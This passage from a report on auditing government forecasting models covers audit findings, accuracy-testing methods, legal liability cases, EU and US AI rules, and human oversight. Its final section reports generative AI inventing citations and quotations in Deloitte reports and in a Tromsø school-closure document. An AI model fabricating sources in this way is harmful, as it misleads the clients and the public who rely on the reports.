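Members of parliament then questioned the court about the audit. In the *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, the court said it had examined only how the police controlled iTrechter's risks, not how the cameras worked technically. It added that about half of the profiles it examined did not explicitly justify why they needed the personal data they used. The police had also taken no measures against indirect discrimination.

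The other check is in the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS*, which covers the finance ministry. Customs officers use risk profiles to choose shipments of strategic goods, such as goods with a military use, for inspection. Customs met none of the Rekenkamer's standards for IT management, so an unauthorised person could have changed the algorithm without leaving a trace. Customs also could not show that the profiles made inspections more successful or reduced the number needed. The police had much better controls than customs, but neither could say how well its algorithm worked, so good procedures are weak evidence of accuracy.

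The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) came closer to measuring accuracy, although the systems it covered do not make forecasts. Ontario doctors can buy AI scribes, which record an appointment and write up the notes, from 20 approved suppliers. Before approving them, the province's purchasing agency gave every bidder the same two simulated consultations and asked medical professionals to assess the notes. Nine of the 20 approved systems made up information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

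The auditors took these results from the assessors' comments and ran no test of their own. They found that accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 points available, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. A bidder needed 371 points for approval, so one that scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could still have been approved with 437. The test may also have overstated the systems' accuracy, because bidders produced their notes without supervision and could have run the recordings through their systems several times.

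The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examined how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI, with cases including automatic target recognition. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), GAO surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one system. Seven expected to monitor their system's outputs continuously after deployment, and three did not know whether they would. Four had identified no operational risks.

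GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot show how common these gaps are across the department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026. The survey also recorded what officials said about monitoring and risk, but did not measure how often a system recognises the right target. GAO's framework of good practice covers AI systems from design to continuous monitoring, but an agency needs staff to apply such a framework, and the Pentagon division responsible for testing and monitoring had filled three of its ten posts.

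Auditors have good reasons to examine process. They can spot a missing risk assessment immediately, but a forecast's outcome may not be known until ten years after the government has spent the money. They can use one list of requirements for both a chatbot and a forecast of prison places. A single outcome also proves little, since a pandemic can upset a careful forecast, and errors can cancel out in a careless one. But a process audit cannot replace measuring accuracy. Some forecasters, including AEMO in Australia and PJM in the United States, already score their own forecasts every year, and an outside auditor could recheck their figures with little effort.

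### An audit of accuracy

An audit of accuracy has to start before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a council uses a random forest to forecast primary pupil numbers, and in 2026 the model predicts 10,500 pupils for 2030. Officials expect a new housing estate to fill quickly, so they raise the forecast to 10,600, and the council publishes that figure.

The council needs to keep the published figure, the model's own output and everything needed to reproduce that output, including the program, the trained trees, the training data and the inputs. This matters more with machine learning than with a spreadsheet, because an office may retrain its model every year and overwrite the old one. If the forecast came from version 3 and the council is using version 7 by 2030, testing version 7 will not explain the error. The council should also choose the baseline and the scoring method now, so that nobody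 can later pick the ones that make the forecast look best. Its baseline is the cohort ratio, which gives 10,450.

In 2030, the schools have 10,000 primary pupils. The published forecast was 6% too high, the model's own output 5% and the spreadsheet baseline 4.5%. The council would have done better with the spreadsheet, but one total is too little evidence for dropping the model. A fairer test would score both methods in every planning area over several years.

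**Split the error.** The auditor changes one thing at a time, rerunning the stored model where necessary:

| Step | Result | Part of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Published forecast | 10,600 | |
| Remove the officials' adjustment | 10,500 | 100 from judgement |
| Put in the births and new homes that actually followed | 10,240 | 260 from inputs |
| Subtract the model's usual error when its inputs are right | 10,200 | 40 from the model |
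| Compare with the actual number | 10,000 | 200 from changed conditions |

The first two parts are simple to calculate, but the last two need an estimate of how the model performs under normal conditions. The auditor checks the forecasts the model made with correct inputs when it was back-tested on years before 2026. If those were 40 pupils too high on average, she counts 40 as the model's own error. The remaining error of 200 pupils is new, which suggests that the relationship between the inputs and pupil numbers has changed, perhaps because families in new homes have fewer children than before.

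The auditor can check this by training a new model of the same kind on data up to 2030 and testing it on recent cases held back from training. If it forecasts those well, the old model had probably gone out of date. If it does no better than the old model, the method probably lacks something important, such as house prices, and more of the 200 is due to the model.

The split is only approximate. The 40 is an average, and the model's error in any one year could be well above or below it. Correcting births first can also give a different result from correcting homes first, because a decision tree may treat new homes differently depending on the number of births. The auditor should state the order she used, or try several and average the results. Even a rough split is useful for choosing a remedy, which is better information from developers if housing was late and retraining the model if conditions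 changed.

### Testing a 10% level

A single outcome can rarely show that a probability was wrong, so forecasts with probabilities need to be tested against many outcomes. For example, a forecast of peak electricity demand may give a level with a 10% probability of exceedance (POE). Five regions, each with a summer and a winter peak, produce 30 results in three years. If the probabilities are right, about 3 of the 30 peaks should exceed their 10% POE levels.

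If the results are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k peaks passing:

chance of k = (number of ways to choose k results from 30) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(30 − k)

Adding the chances for k and every higher number shows how surprising a count of k would be. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a faulty forecast, whose levels are exceeded 20% of the time instead of 10%.

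| Peaks above the 10% level | Chance of at least this many if the levels are right | Chance if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 96% |
| 5 | 18% | 74% |
| 7 | 2.6% | 39% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 24% |

If the levels were right, 8 or more of the 30 peaks would pass them less than 1% of the time, so an auditor who counted 8 would have good reason to call the levels too low. But a threshold this strict misses many bad forecasts. Even if peaks passed the levels twice as often as they should, the count would reach 8 only about a quarter of the time. The test is also poor at detecting levels that are too high, which lead to overbuilding, because even with correct levels there is about a 4% chance that no peak would pass them.

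Shared weather weakens the test further. One heatwave can raise demand in several neighbouring regions in the same week, so their results are not independent. In the extreme case, demand exceeds the levels in all five regions or in none. The auditor then has only 6 separate results, each counted five times, and a count of 8 or more means that peaks exceeded the levels in at least 2 of the 6 seasons. The chance of that is about 11%, even if the levels are right.

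Real regions are somewhere between these extremes. If the correlation between any two regions' results in the same season were 0.3, the 30 results would contain about as much information as 14 independent ones, because 30 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3) is 13.6. Results from different years can also be correlated, since a forecaster who underestimates population growth one year will often do so again the next.

An auditor can rerun the stored model with the actual temperatures to remove some of the weather's influence, then check whether each peak was unusually high for that weather. This makes errors in the rest of the model easier to see, but it doesn't test whether the forecaster gave hot summers the right probability.

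### How weather services score their forecasts

Weather services store and score forecasts as a matter of routine. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body with its headquarters in England, issues global forecasts several times a day. It compares them with what weather stations, balloons and satellites later measure, and publishes the results. One common measure is skill:

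skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the baseline)

Skill is the fraction by which a forecast reduces the error of a baseline, such as the average weather for the time of year. If the baseline is typically off by 4°C and the forecast by 1°C, the skill is 0.75. A skill of zero means the forecast was no better than the baseline, and a negative skill means it was worse.

Weather services test probabilities in the same way as the POE levels, but with far more cases. When the forecast gives a 10% chance of rain, it should rain about 10% of the time. Over 3,000 such forecasts, that means rain on about 300 occasions, with a standard deviation of about 16 if the cases are independent. If the true rate were 12%, it would rain on about 360, and the error would be obvious. Here too, the cases aren't fully independent because neighbouring towns and days share weather, but a service can collect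 enough cases that this hardly matters.

This routine made it easier to judge machine learning. From 2023, the European centre ran an experimental neural network, trained on decades of past weather, alongside its physics-based model and published scores for both. The network did better on many measures, including the paths of tropical cyclones, by up to 20%. The centre put it into regular service in February 2025 and kept the physics-based model running. In 2025, researchers also scored forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind separately and found that leading machine learning models did worse on them than the physics-based model. An average over all days would have hidden this weakness. It is a mild case of the problem of changed conditions, since a record is by definition outside the past data.

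Planning agencies could copy most of this by storing every forecast, comparing it with a baseline and running a new model beside the old one before relying on it. But they get outcomes less often. A service that forecasts tomorrow's temperature at 1,000 stations has 1,000 results by the following night, while a region has one summer peak a year and a new road has one opening year.

Unlike a weather forecast, a planning forecast can change the outcome it predicts. A government that reads a forecast of a power shortage may build enough capacity to prevent it, and the forecast then looks wrong. A high risk score for a family can look wrong for the same reason, if it led to help that prevented the harm.

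Planners can get results sooner by scoring the parts of a forecast, such as births, homes finished and new electricity connections, each year, and by scoring the early years of a long forecast as they pass. A good score after one year is only weak evidence that the forecast will be accurate in year ten, as with PJM's first data centre figures.

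## Who answers when a forecast fails

An auditor can divide the invented council's error of 600 pupils among judgement, inputs, model and changed conditions, but that doesn't hold anyone accountable. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, requires a forum with some power over an actor, and a failed forecast usually has several actors: the modeller who built it, perhaps a vendor who sold it, the agency that used it, and the minister or council leader who approved the decision. Each could in principle have to explain, pay or resign. The best-documented cases come from a toll tunnel, a dam, a power grid and two benefit systems. Only one, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, involved machine learning, but the others show how courts and governments are likely to respond when a machine learning model fails.

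### Brisbane's Clem7 tunnel

In June 2006 the RiverCity Motorway group offered units to investors to help pay for the Clem7, a toll tunnel in Brisbane. The offer document included a letter in which the engineering consultancy AECOM summarised its traffic forecasts. According to The Construction Index's *Aecom sued* (2012), investors saw a forecast of about 100,000 vehicles a day eighteen months after opening. The tunnel averaged 24,000 a day in its first six months of tolls, from April 2010. RiverCity went into receivership in February 2011. The tunnel, which cost A$3 billion to build, sold for A$618 million in 2013, according to InfraPPP's *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road*.

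That shortfall of 76% was extreme even for a toll road. Traffic on the toll roads that Bain and colleagues collected fell 23% short of forecast on average, with a standard deviation of 26 points, so the Clem7's shortfall was about two standard deviations worse than average. Part of the shortfall arose because the forecast of 100,000 was for a later date. New Matilda's *Tunnels And Toll-Roads* gives AECOM's forecast for the first month as more than 60,000. Against 60,000, the shortfall is 60%, about 1.4 standard deviations worse than average.

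Neither figure shows whether AECOM was liable. In *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 8)* (2016), a Federal Court of Australia judge said the investors' main allegation was that the forecasts lacked reasonable grounds. The investors also alleged that AECOM had failed to disclose important information. AECOM's full report contained a "base" forecast for share buyers and a more cautious "bank" forecast for lenders, but the offer document included only the base forecast.

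AECOM then made its own claims against ten other parties, including an economic research institute, a bank, several builders and a law firm. The judge remarked that these claims had made the case far more complex.

The parties settled in 2016 for A$121 million. After A$19.2 million in legal costs, the 696 investors were left with about A$146,000 each on average, before the company that had funded the lawsuit took its commission. AECOM had already settled with the tunnel's creditors in 2015, for $197 million according to Infrastructure Investor's *AECOM settles Australia toll road lawsuit* (2015) or A$201 million according to ENR's *Arup Settles $1.7B Australia Toll Road Revenue Forecast Suit*. New Matilda reports that the fee for the traffic modelling was A$2.7 million.

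AECOM settled about three months before the trial, which was due to run from September to December 2016, so it never had to explain its forecast in court. Apart from the sum, the terms are confidential, and Local Transport Today's *AECOM offers settlement to investors in Oz toll road flop* (2016) notes that the defendants admitted nothing. No court has ruled on whether the forecast was careless. Arup also settled over another Australian toll road, and the investment bank Macquarie Capital paid $38 million to settle claims that projections were inflated, as Infrastructure Investor's *Settlement shows cost of getting traffic forecasts wrong* reports. AECOM reportedly stopped forecasting traffic for Australian toll roads, which may have been the most lasting consequence for the firm.

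### Careless or merely wrong

Under Australian company law, a statement about the future counts as misleading if the person who made it had no reasonable grounds for it. Similarly, a court deciding a negligence claim considers what a careful person would have done with the information available at the time, so an honest, competent forecast breaks no duty even if it turns out badly wrong. Liability for the error itself would be unworkable, because a grid operator whose 10% probability of exceedance (POE) level for peak demand was exactly right would still have to pay damages about one year in ten.

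Under section 9 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act, a court should weigh how likely the harm was without precautions, how serious it would be, how burdensome the precautions were and how useful the activity is. Judges rarely do this by calculation, but an example with numbers shows how the factors interact. Suppose an agency's forecasting software has a 5% chance each year of failing unnoticed, which would cost residents £2 million, and a £20,000 programme of checks would catch 60% of such failures. The checks are worth 0.05 × 0.6 × £2 million, or £60,000 a year, so an agency that skipped them would struggle to defend itself. If the chance of failure were 1%, the checks would be worth only £12,000 a year, and skipping them could be reasonable even if the software then failed.

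### Wivenhoe Dam

The Brisbane floods of January 2011 led to a long legal fight over how public officials should use a forecast. Engineers at Wivenhoe Dam had to decide how much water to release before the heaviest rain arrived. Early releases would make room for the flood but could submerge rural bridges. Their manual required them to use rainfall forecasts when choosing a strategy, and to put the safety of the dam and the protection of the city ahead of the bridges.

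By 11 January the engineers had to release huge volumes of water to keep the dam from failing. The dam contributed between 39% and 51% of the river's peak flow at Moggill, on the edge of Brisbane, according to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' summary of its judgment in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019). The owner of a flooded sports shop sued on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses. Its expert simulated how the flood would have gone if the engineers had kept space free in the dam when the forecasts pointed to rain. The judge accepted three of the simulations, and the shop stayed dry in the one he used to decide what had caused the damage. He found that the engineers had systematically failed to apply a manual they had drafted themselves, and that their failures were not reasonable mistakes made in the heat of the moment. He assigned 50%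 of the liability to Seqwater, the public body that owned the dam, 30% to SunWater, a contractor, and 20% to the State of Queensland.

SunWater and the state settled. Seqwater appealed and won in September 2021, because the appeal court applied a different test. Section 36 of the same Act protects a public authority unless its conduct was so unreasonable that no authority with its functions could properly consider it reasonable. Hearsay, a Queensland barristers' journal, sets out the appeal judges' scale of conduct:

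1. the preferred or correct course, even if somebody could foresee harm;
2. an error of judgement that was not unreasonable;
3. something a reasonable person taking proper precautions would not have done;
4. something so unreasonable that the court cannot imagine anyone in that position thinking it reasonable.

An ordinary defendant is liable from the third grade, but a public authority protected by section 36 is liable only at the fourth. According to Barry Nilsson's *Water authority levels a dam good defence* (2021), the appeal judges examined the engineers' choices, including their reliance on rain that had already fallen, and found no evidence that their conduct reached the fourth grade. The engineers were all experienced and had agreed on each step, which counted in Seqwater's favour. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in April 2022. The claimants recovered half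 of their damages, and Barry Nilsson puts the half they lost at around A$440 million.

In Crown Law's *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)*, lawyers for the Queensland government welcomed the wider room to defend negligence claims. But the protection depends on which law applies. About a month later, the same appeal court held the Murray Darling Basin Authority, a federal water body, to the ordinary standard of care, according to *MDBA unable to escape potential liability* (2021) by Banton Group, the claimants' lawyers.

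The complaint at Wivenhoe was that officials gave a forecast too little weight. An agency that buys a better model may therefore have to justify ignoring its forecasts as well as relying on them.

### Grid operators that nobody can sue

Texas requires ERCOT, its grid operator, to publish a yearly report comparing expected supply and demand for at least five years ahead. The reports for 2011 and 2012 projected that severe shortages were likely. Panda, a group of private-equity investors, says it relied on them when it decided to spend billions of dollars on three power stations. After construction began, ERCOT changed its forecast to a surplus. Panda sued for more than $2 billion, alleging fraud and negligent misrepresentation.

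In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court dismissed *CPS Energy v. Electric Reliability Council of Texas* without considering whether the forecasts were careless. It held that ERCOT, a private non-profit corporation, shares the state's immunity from lawsuits because a state regulator has complete authority over its operations and budget. The court also reasoned that ERCOT could pay damages only by raising the fee it charges electricity buyers and sellers, so consumers would end up paying.

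Four justices disagreed, pointing out that no statute makes ERCOT part of the government and arguing that extending immunity to private bodies undermines public trust, according to the Texas Tribune's *ERCOT can’t be sued over power grid failures during 2021 winter storm* (2023). The majority replied that ERCOT is accountable to the state and listed legislators' reforms, including replacing the way ERCOT chooses its board and requiring power stations to prepare for cold weather. But those reforms followed the deadly storm of 2021, and none of them dealt with the 2011 forecasts. The regulator can fine ERCOT or remove it from its role, and Panda's own lawyers conceded that the regulator could have controlled the data in the reports. The judgment gives no sign that the regulator used those powers over the forecasts.

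Australia's energy market operator, AEMO, tries to limit its liability with a notice in its *2026 Electricity Statement of Opportunities* (2026). AEMO states that it cannot guarantee the forecasts and that, as far as the law allows, it is "not liable (whether by reason of negligence or otherwise)" for what they contain. It also says that users should check the forecasts independently. That is a lot to ask of investors, since the law requires AEMO to publish the outlook partly for their use and few of them could rerun a simulation of the whole market.

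There is still a case for the notice. AEMO publishes its forecasts free for everyone, and if it had to compensate any investor who lost money on them, it might publish vaguer forecasts or fewer of them. Australia instead requires AEMO to explain its forecasts. AER's *Forecasting best practice guidelines* (2026), from the national energy regulator, call for forecasts that are as accurate as possible, draw on comprehensive information and have no bias. AEMO has to show how it complied, as it did in its *2025 Forecasting Best Practice Compliance Report* (2025), in addition to publishing a yearly accuracy report. For a planning forecast, this may do more good than a lawsuit, because AEMO has to explain itself every year, whether or not anyone has lost money.

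### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used averaging, not forecasting or machine learning, to estimate what benefit claimants had earned. It compared the income they had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the two did not match and the claimant could not supply proof, the system divided the yearly figure evenly across 26 fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual earnings.

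Suppose a student works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight, then claims benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. Her yearly income is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight of her claim and bill her, although she filled in every form correctly.

The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. It repaid that money, and according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, class action members also received about A$112 million under a 2021 settlement. They appealed in 2024, after a royal commission revealed new evidence of what officials knew, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

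The royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel witnesses, reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful without a change in the law, and it rejected part of the evidence of Scott Morrison, the responsible minister at the start and later prime minister. A separate investigation found in 2024 that twelve current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct, but it could not penalise those who had already left. The former head of the department that ran the scheme resigned from a later defence post, but no minister resigned over Robodebt. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it, and reversed that decision in February 2025.

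The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026) argues that people decided on Robodebt and automated data-matching made it possible. The method was easy to explain, and any official could have worked through the student's example on paper. Some staff did object, yet the scheme ran for years. Public bodies that use black boxes are often told to make them explainable. That would help, but Robodebt lacked someone with the power to stop the scheme who was willing to listen.

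### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff who received a flagged file did not learn why the model had picked it.

Officials used the model to choose whom to check, and a harsh reading of the law caused most of the harm that followed. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as failing to document part of their own contribution, had to repay the whole benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. Families lost homes and jobs. DWP's model for Universal Credit advances also refers some groups too often, but a wrong referral there typically delays a payment by a day, so much of the difference in harm comes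 from what the agency does after the score.

A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but its leader, Mark Rutte, became prime minister again after the election two months later. Prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation of the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, so one part of the state paid another. Families who qualify receive at least €30,000, and the cost to taxpayers has reached billions of euros.

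### Who carries the loss

| Case | Who explained in public | Who paid | Who bore the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clem7 | Nobody at trial | AECOM and the RiverCity companies | Investors and lenders |
| Wivenhoe | Engineers and their employers, in court | SunWater and the state | Flooded residents and businesses |
| ERCOT forecasts | Nobody in court | Nobody | Panda's investors |
| Robodebt | Ministers and officials, at an inquiry | Taxpayers | Claimants |
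| Dutch benefits | Ministers and officials, in parliament | Taxpayers | Parents and children |

Those responsible for a failed forecast rarely both paid for it and explained it. The private forecaster paid but gave no explanation. The two governments explained their failures at length, but the money they paid was public. Failures did not reliably lead to resignations either, since no minister resigned over Robodebt and the Dutch prime minister went on to lead the next cabinet.

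All five cases also involved people with losses large enough to fight over. Ordinary planning errors spread smaller losses across many people. If a council wastes £6 million on school buildings in a district of 100,000 households, each household loses £60, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Electricity customers are in the same position when capacity prices rise because of forecast demand from data centres that are never built. Elections, auditors and the press are the only forums for holding anyone to account for such errors, and they depend on someone having published the forecast alongside the outcome.

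### Rules for scores, and a gap for forecasts

The laws that now apply to machine learning in government mostly protect people from decisions about them as individuals. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered a credit score that SCHUFA, a German agency, had produced for a woman who was unable to get a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself the automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges as saying that there would otherwise be a gap in protection. The bank would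 be responsible for a decision it could not explain, while the agency that could explain the score would not be responsible for it. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty now falls on the scoring agency, not just the lender. In 2025 the same court added that people have a right to an intelligible explanation of how the procedure used their data, and that providing a formula is not enough.

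By the same logic, a vendor would be making the decision itself if officials followed its fraud score almost every time. DWP's arrangement would probably not be covered, because its staff never see the score and UK courts no longer have to follow new EU rulings.

The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, and safety components in road traffic or the supply of water, gas and electricity. Providers will have to manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Public bodies will have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed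 them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

One reason was that the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026, with the rest still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that its research service keeps up to date. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels has only given itself more time. Benefit claimants could make the opposite complaint, since they must wait sixteen months longer for the protections.

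In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum on the use of AI by US federal agencies. When an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on rights or safety, the agency must test the system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The memorandum gives citizens no right to sue, and it does not apply to county child protection offices or grid operators like PJM.

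Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. Departments must score each system's impact on a four-level scale, publish the result, and explain decisions to the people affected. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. Policy Options' *Carney’s AI push risks harm as Ottawa automates public services* (2026) cites immigration errors and breakdowns in social assistance as evidence of how automated services fail without human judgement.

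Hardly any of these rules apply to planning forecasts. A neural network that forecasts pupil numbers makes no decision about any child, and a ten-year forecast of peak demand is not a safety component, unlike a system that monitors water pressure. Lewis Silkin notes more generally that not every AI system in a listed sector counts as high-risk. A model that helps a government choose between two power stations could therefore affect millions of people and fall outside all of these rules.

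### Care with a model nobody can fully explain

If a forecast from a random forest goes wrong, a court can't learn much by asking the modeller why it produced that number. Courts have faced the same problem with drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. Judges look at whether trials supported the drug, and whether the doctor monitored the patient and stopped the drug when things went wrong. The equivalents for a forecaster are a back-test on the latest years, a comparison with a baseline, regular checks once the model is in use, and a fallback.

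Choosing the model carefully also matters. In the fertility study by Ciganda and colleagues, a regression whose coefficients could be published did about as well as the neural network. It seems hard to call an agency reasonable if it gives up its ability to explain a forecast by using a black box that is no more accurate. But where the black box is clearly better, refusing to use it could be careless.

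The bigger obstacle for claimants is proof. The Wivenhoe claimants had a manual against which to judge the engineers' decisions, and records good enough to simulate the flood again. A claimant has neither if the agency has retrained its model and overwritten the old version. Claims are harder still against a public authority with protection like section 36, because it becomes very difficult to argue that no reasonable council would have relied on a product if every council buys it.

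The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They let a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove, as long as the claimant shows that a defect is likely. But they compensate people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone whose benefit stopped because of a faulty score would get nothing under them.

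### The person in the loop

Legislators have mostly responded to these worries by requiring a person to oversee the system. Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, examined 41 such policies in a 2022 paper and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people oversee these systems poorly, since they tend to follow bad advice and override good advice. Second, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools by offering a safeguard that doesn't work, and they shift responsibility to frontline staff.

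The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named that last effect the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and in her account a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the machine's reputation. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected in a confusing situation and left the flying to pilots who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude. An employee reviewing requests for Universal Credit advances could be in a similar position. If she wrongly declines an honest request, the file shows her decision, and she does not know that a model sent her the case.

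Higher up, the problem is instead that there are too many people to blame. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that none of them seems responsible for the whole. AECOM's ten cross-claims are a commercial example, and the Dutch auditors found a bureaucratic one in two of nine organisations, which had outsourced an algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for what.

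These criticisms are strong, but they don't show that agencies should remove people from these decisions. Robodebt largely removed them, and the students it billed had trouble finding anyone who would look at their payslips. Staff who can hear appeals are valuable even if they monitor the model poorly. Oversight can also work when staff have other information and the authority to act on it, as Allegheny County's call screeners did. Green would allow human oversight if agencies first showed by experiment that staff could do what was asked of them, and submitted that evidence for public review before using the system.

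Courts can also assign responsibility when many people contributed to an error. The Wivenhoe appeal judges treated the engineers as a team, so for the purpose of causation it did not matter who was on shift when a particular mistake happened. The trial judge had divided liability among three employers by percentage. In the SCHUFA case, where responsibility could have fallen between two organisations, the court made the upstream one responsible. These methods work only if a court will hear the case, and ERCOT's immunity prevented that.

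### One answerable agency

A simpler solution is to hold the agency that uses the model fully responsible, whoever built it. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes from their use*, argues for clear rules and enforceable accountability that cover vendors' tools as well as an agency's own. The agency chose the model, decides what happens to the people the model flags, and can switch it off. A claimant would have one body to complain to, and the agency could recover money from the vendor through its contract.

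Making the agency pay also changes which models are worth using. In the earlier example of 500 flagged claims, checks broke even at about £51 each. If the agency also had to pay £25 to each of the 455 honest people it delayed, the break-even cost would drop to about £29. An agency whose checks cost £40 each would find the model worth using only if it didn't have to compensate those people.

The Texas judges' objection applies here, because a public body pays damages with public money, and officials who do not pay personally may not change their behavior much. A vendor with no liability also has less reason to test its product, and may be the only party able to explain it. Contracts can fix part of this by requiring the vendor to keep old versions of its product, hand over test results and share the cost of its own errors. A small council buying from a large supplier may be unable to get such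 terms, so central government would have to set them.

Agencies may also avoid good models. A model leaves a record of every mistake, while a caseworker's unrecorded hunch seldom leads to a lawsuit. If agencies are liable only for a model's errors, they may go back to relying on hunches, even where people are treated worse as a result. To prevent this, the same standard of liability would have to apply to both.

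Full liability suits scores given to individuals better than planning forecasts. A wrongly flagged claimant has an identifiable loss, and the agency can put it right cheaply. Nearly every forecast of pupil numbers or peak demand will be somewhat wrong, and the losses spread over everyone or fall on investors who were free to make their own estimates. For those forecasts, a more sensible duty is the one AEMO already has, to publish the errors each year and say what it will change. A named official should explain both to a committee that can refuse to fund the next project.

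## Language models as advisers to planners

Planners also use language models, AI systems trained on text that answer questions and draft analysis in ordinary language. Planners seem to use them mostly for work other than the forecast itself, such as summarising research, writing up the case for a decision, searching long documents or checking code. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, mentions Redbox, a UK government tool for ministers' paperwork, and argues that such systems should support policymakers' judgement without replacing it.

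Three well-documented cases from 2025 all went wrong. They can't show how often this kind of work goes well, because journalists rarely write about sound reports. There is no evidence that a language model produced a forecast in any of them.

### Invented footnotes in Australia and Canada

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates welfare penalties. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, then alerted the media to false references in it, according to Newsday (2025).

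Deloitte's report cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote, and a journal article that does not exist. It also attributed a quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judge's orders in *Amato*, a 2019 court case about a Robodebt debt. The orders contain neither the quotation nor paragraphs with those numbers.

The department, DEWR, released emails under freedom of information law that include comments an official sent Deloitte three days before delivery. The official listed twelve problems, nine of them broken links and three involving page numbers. None was about whether a cited work existed. In August, after a journalist's questions, officials looked up the sources one by one and marked dozens for review, some only because of a wrong date.

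Deloitte at first said that the errors were limited to footnotes and the reference list. In September it told Australia's finance department that its staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to a different use of AI, analysing computer code. It wrote to Deloitte that the firm had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI, and asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back. Deloitte repaid the money, about 22% of the contract, according to CFO Dive. The firm corrected the references, rewrote its summary of *Amato* and stood by its findings.

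Unlike that review, the C$1.6 million report Deloitte wrote for Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province short of nurses and doctors, was a plan, meant to guide ten years of hiring. It cites research papers that don't exist, as The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* revealed in November 2025. According to CTV News, one invented paper was about the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers locally instead of overseas. Fortune (2025) reports that the plan drew on invented papers for its cost-effectiveness analyses, so here the false references could have affected its advice. In The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, the firm accepts responsibility for the quality of its work and stands by its recommendations.

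### School closures in Tromsø

In February 2025 the municipality of Tromsø, in northern Norway, proposed closing eight schools. Its reasons included half-empty buildings, overdue repairs and demographic change (Tromsø kommune, 2025). A separate evidence document combined population projections with a chapter on research. Staff at the local university could not find several of the studies it cited, and journalists could trace only seven of its 18 listed sources, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. The municipality admitted using AI and withdrew the proposal.

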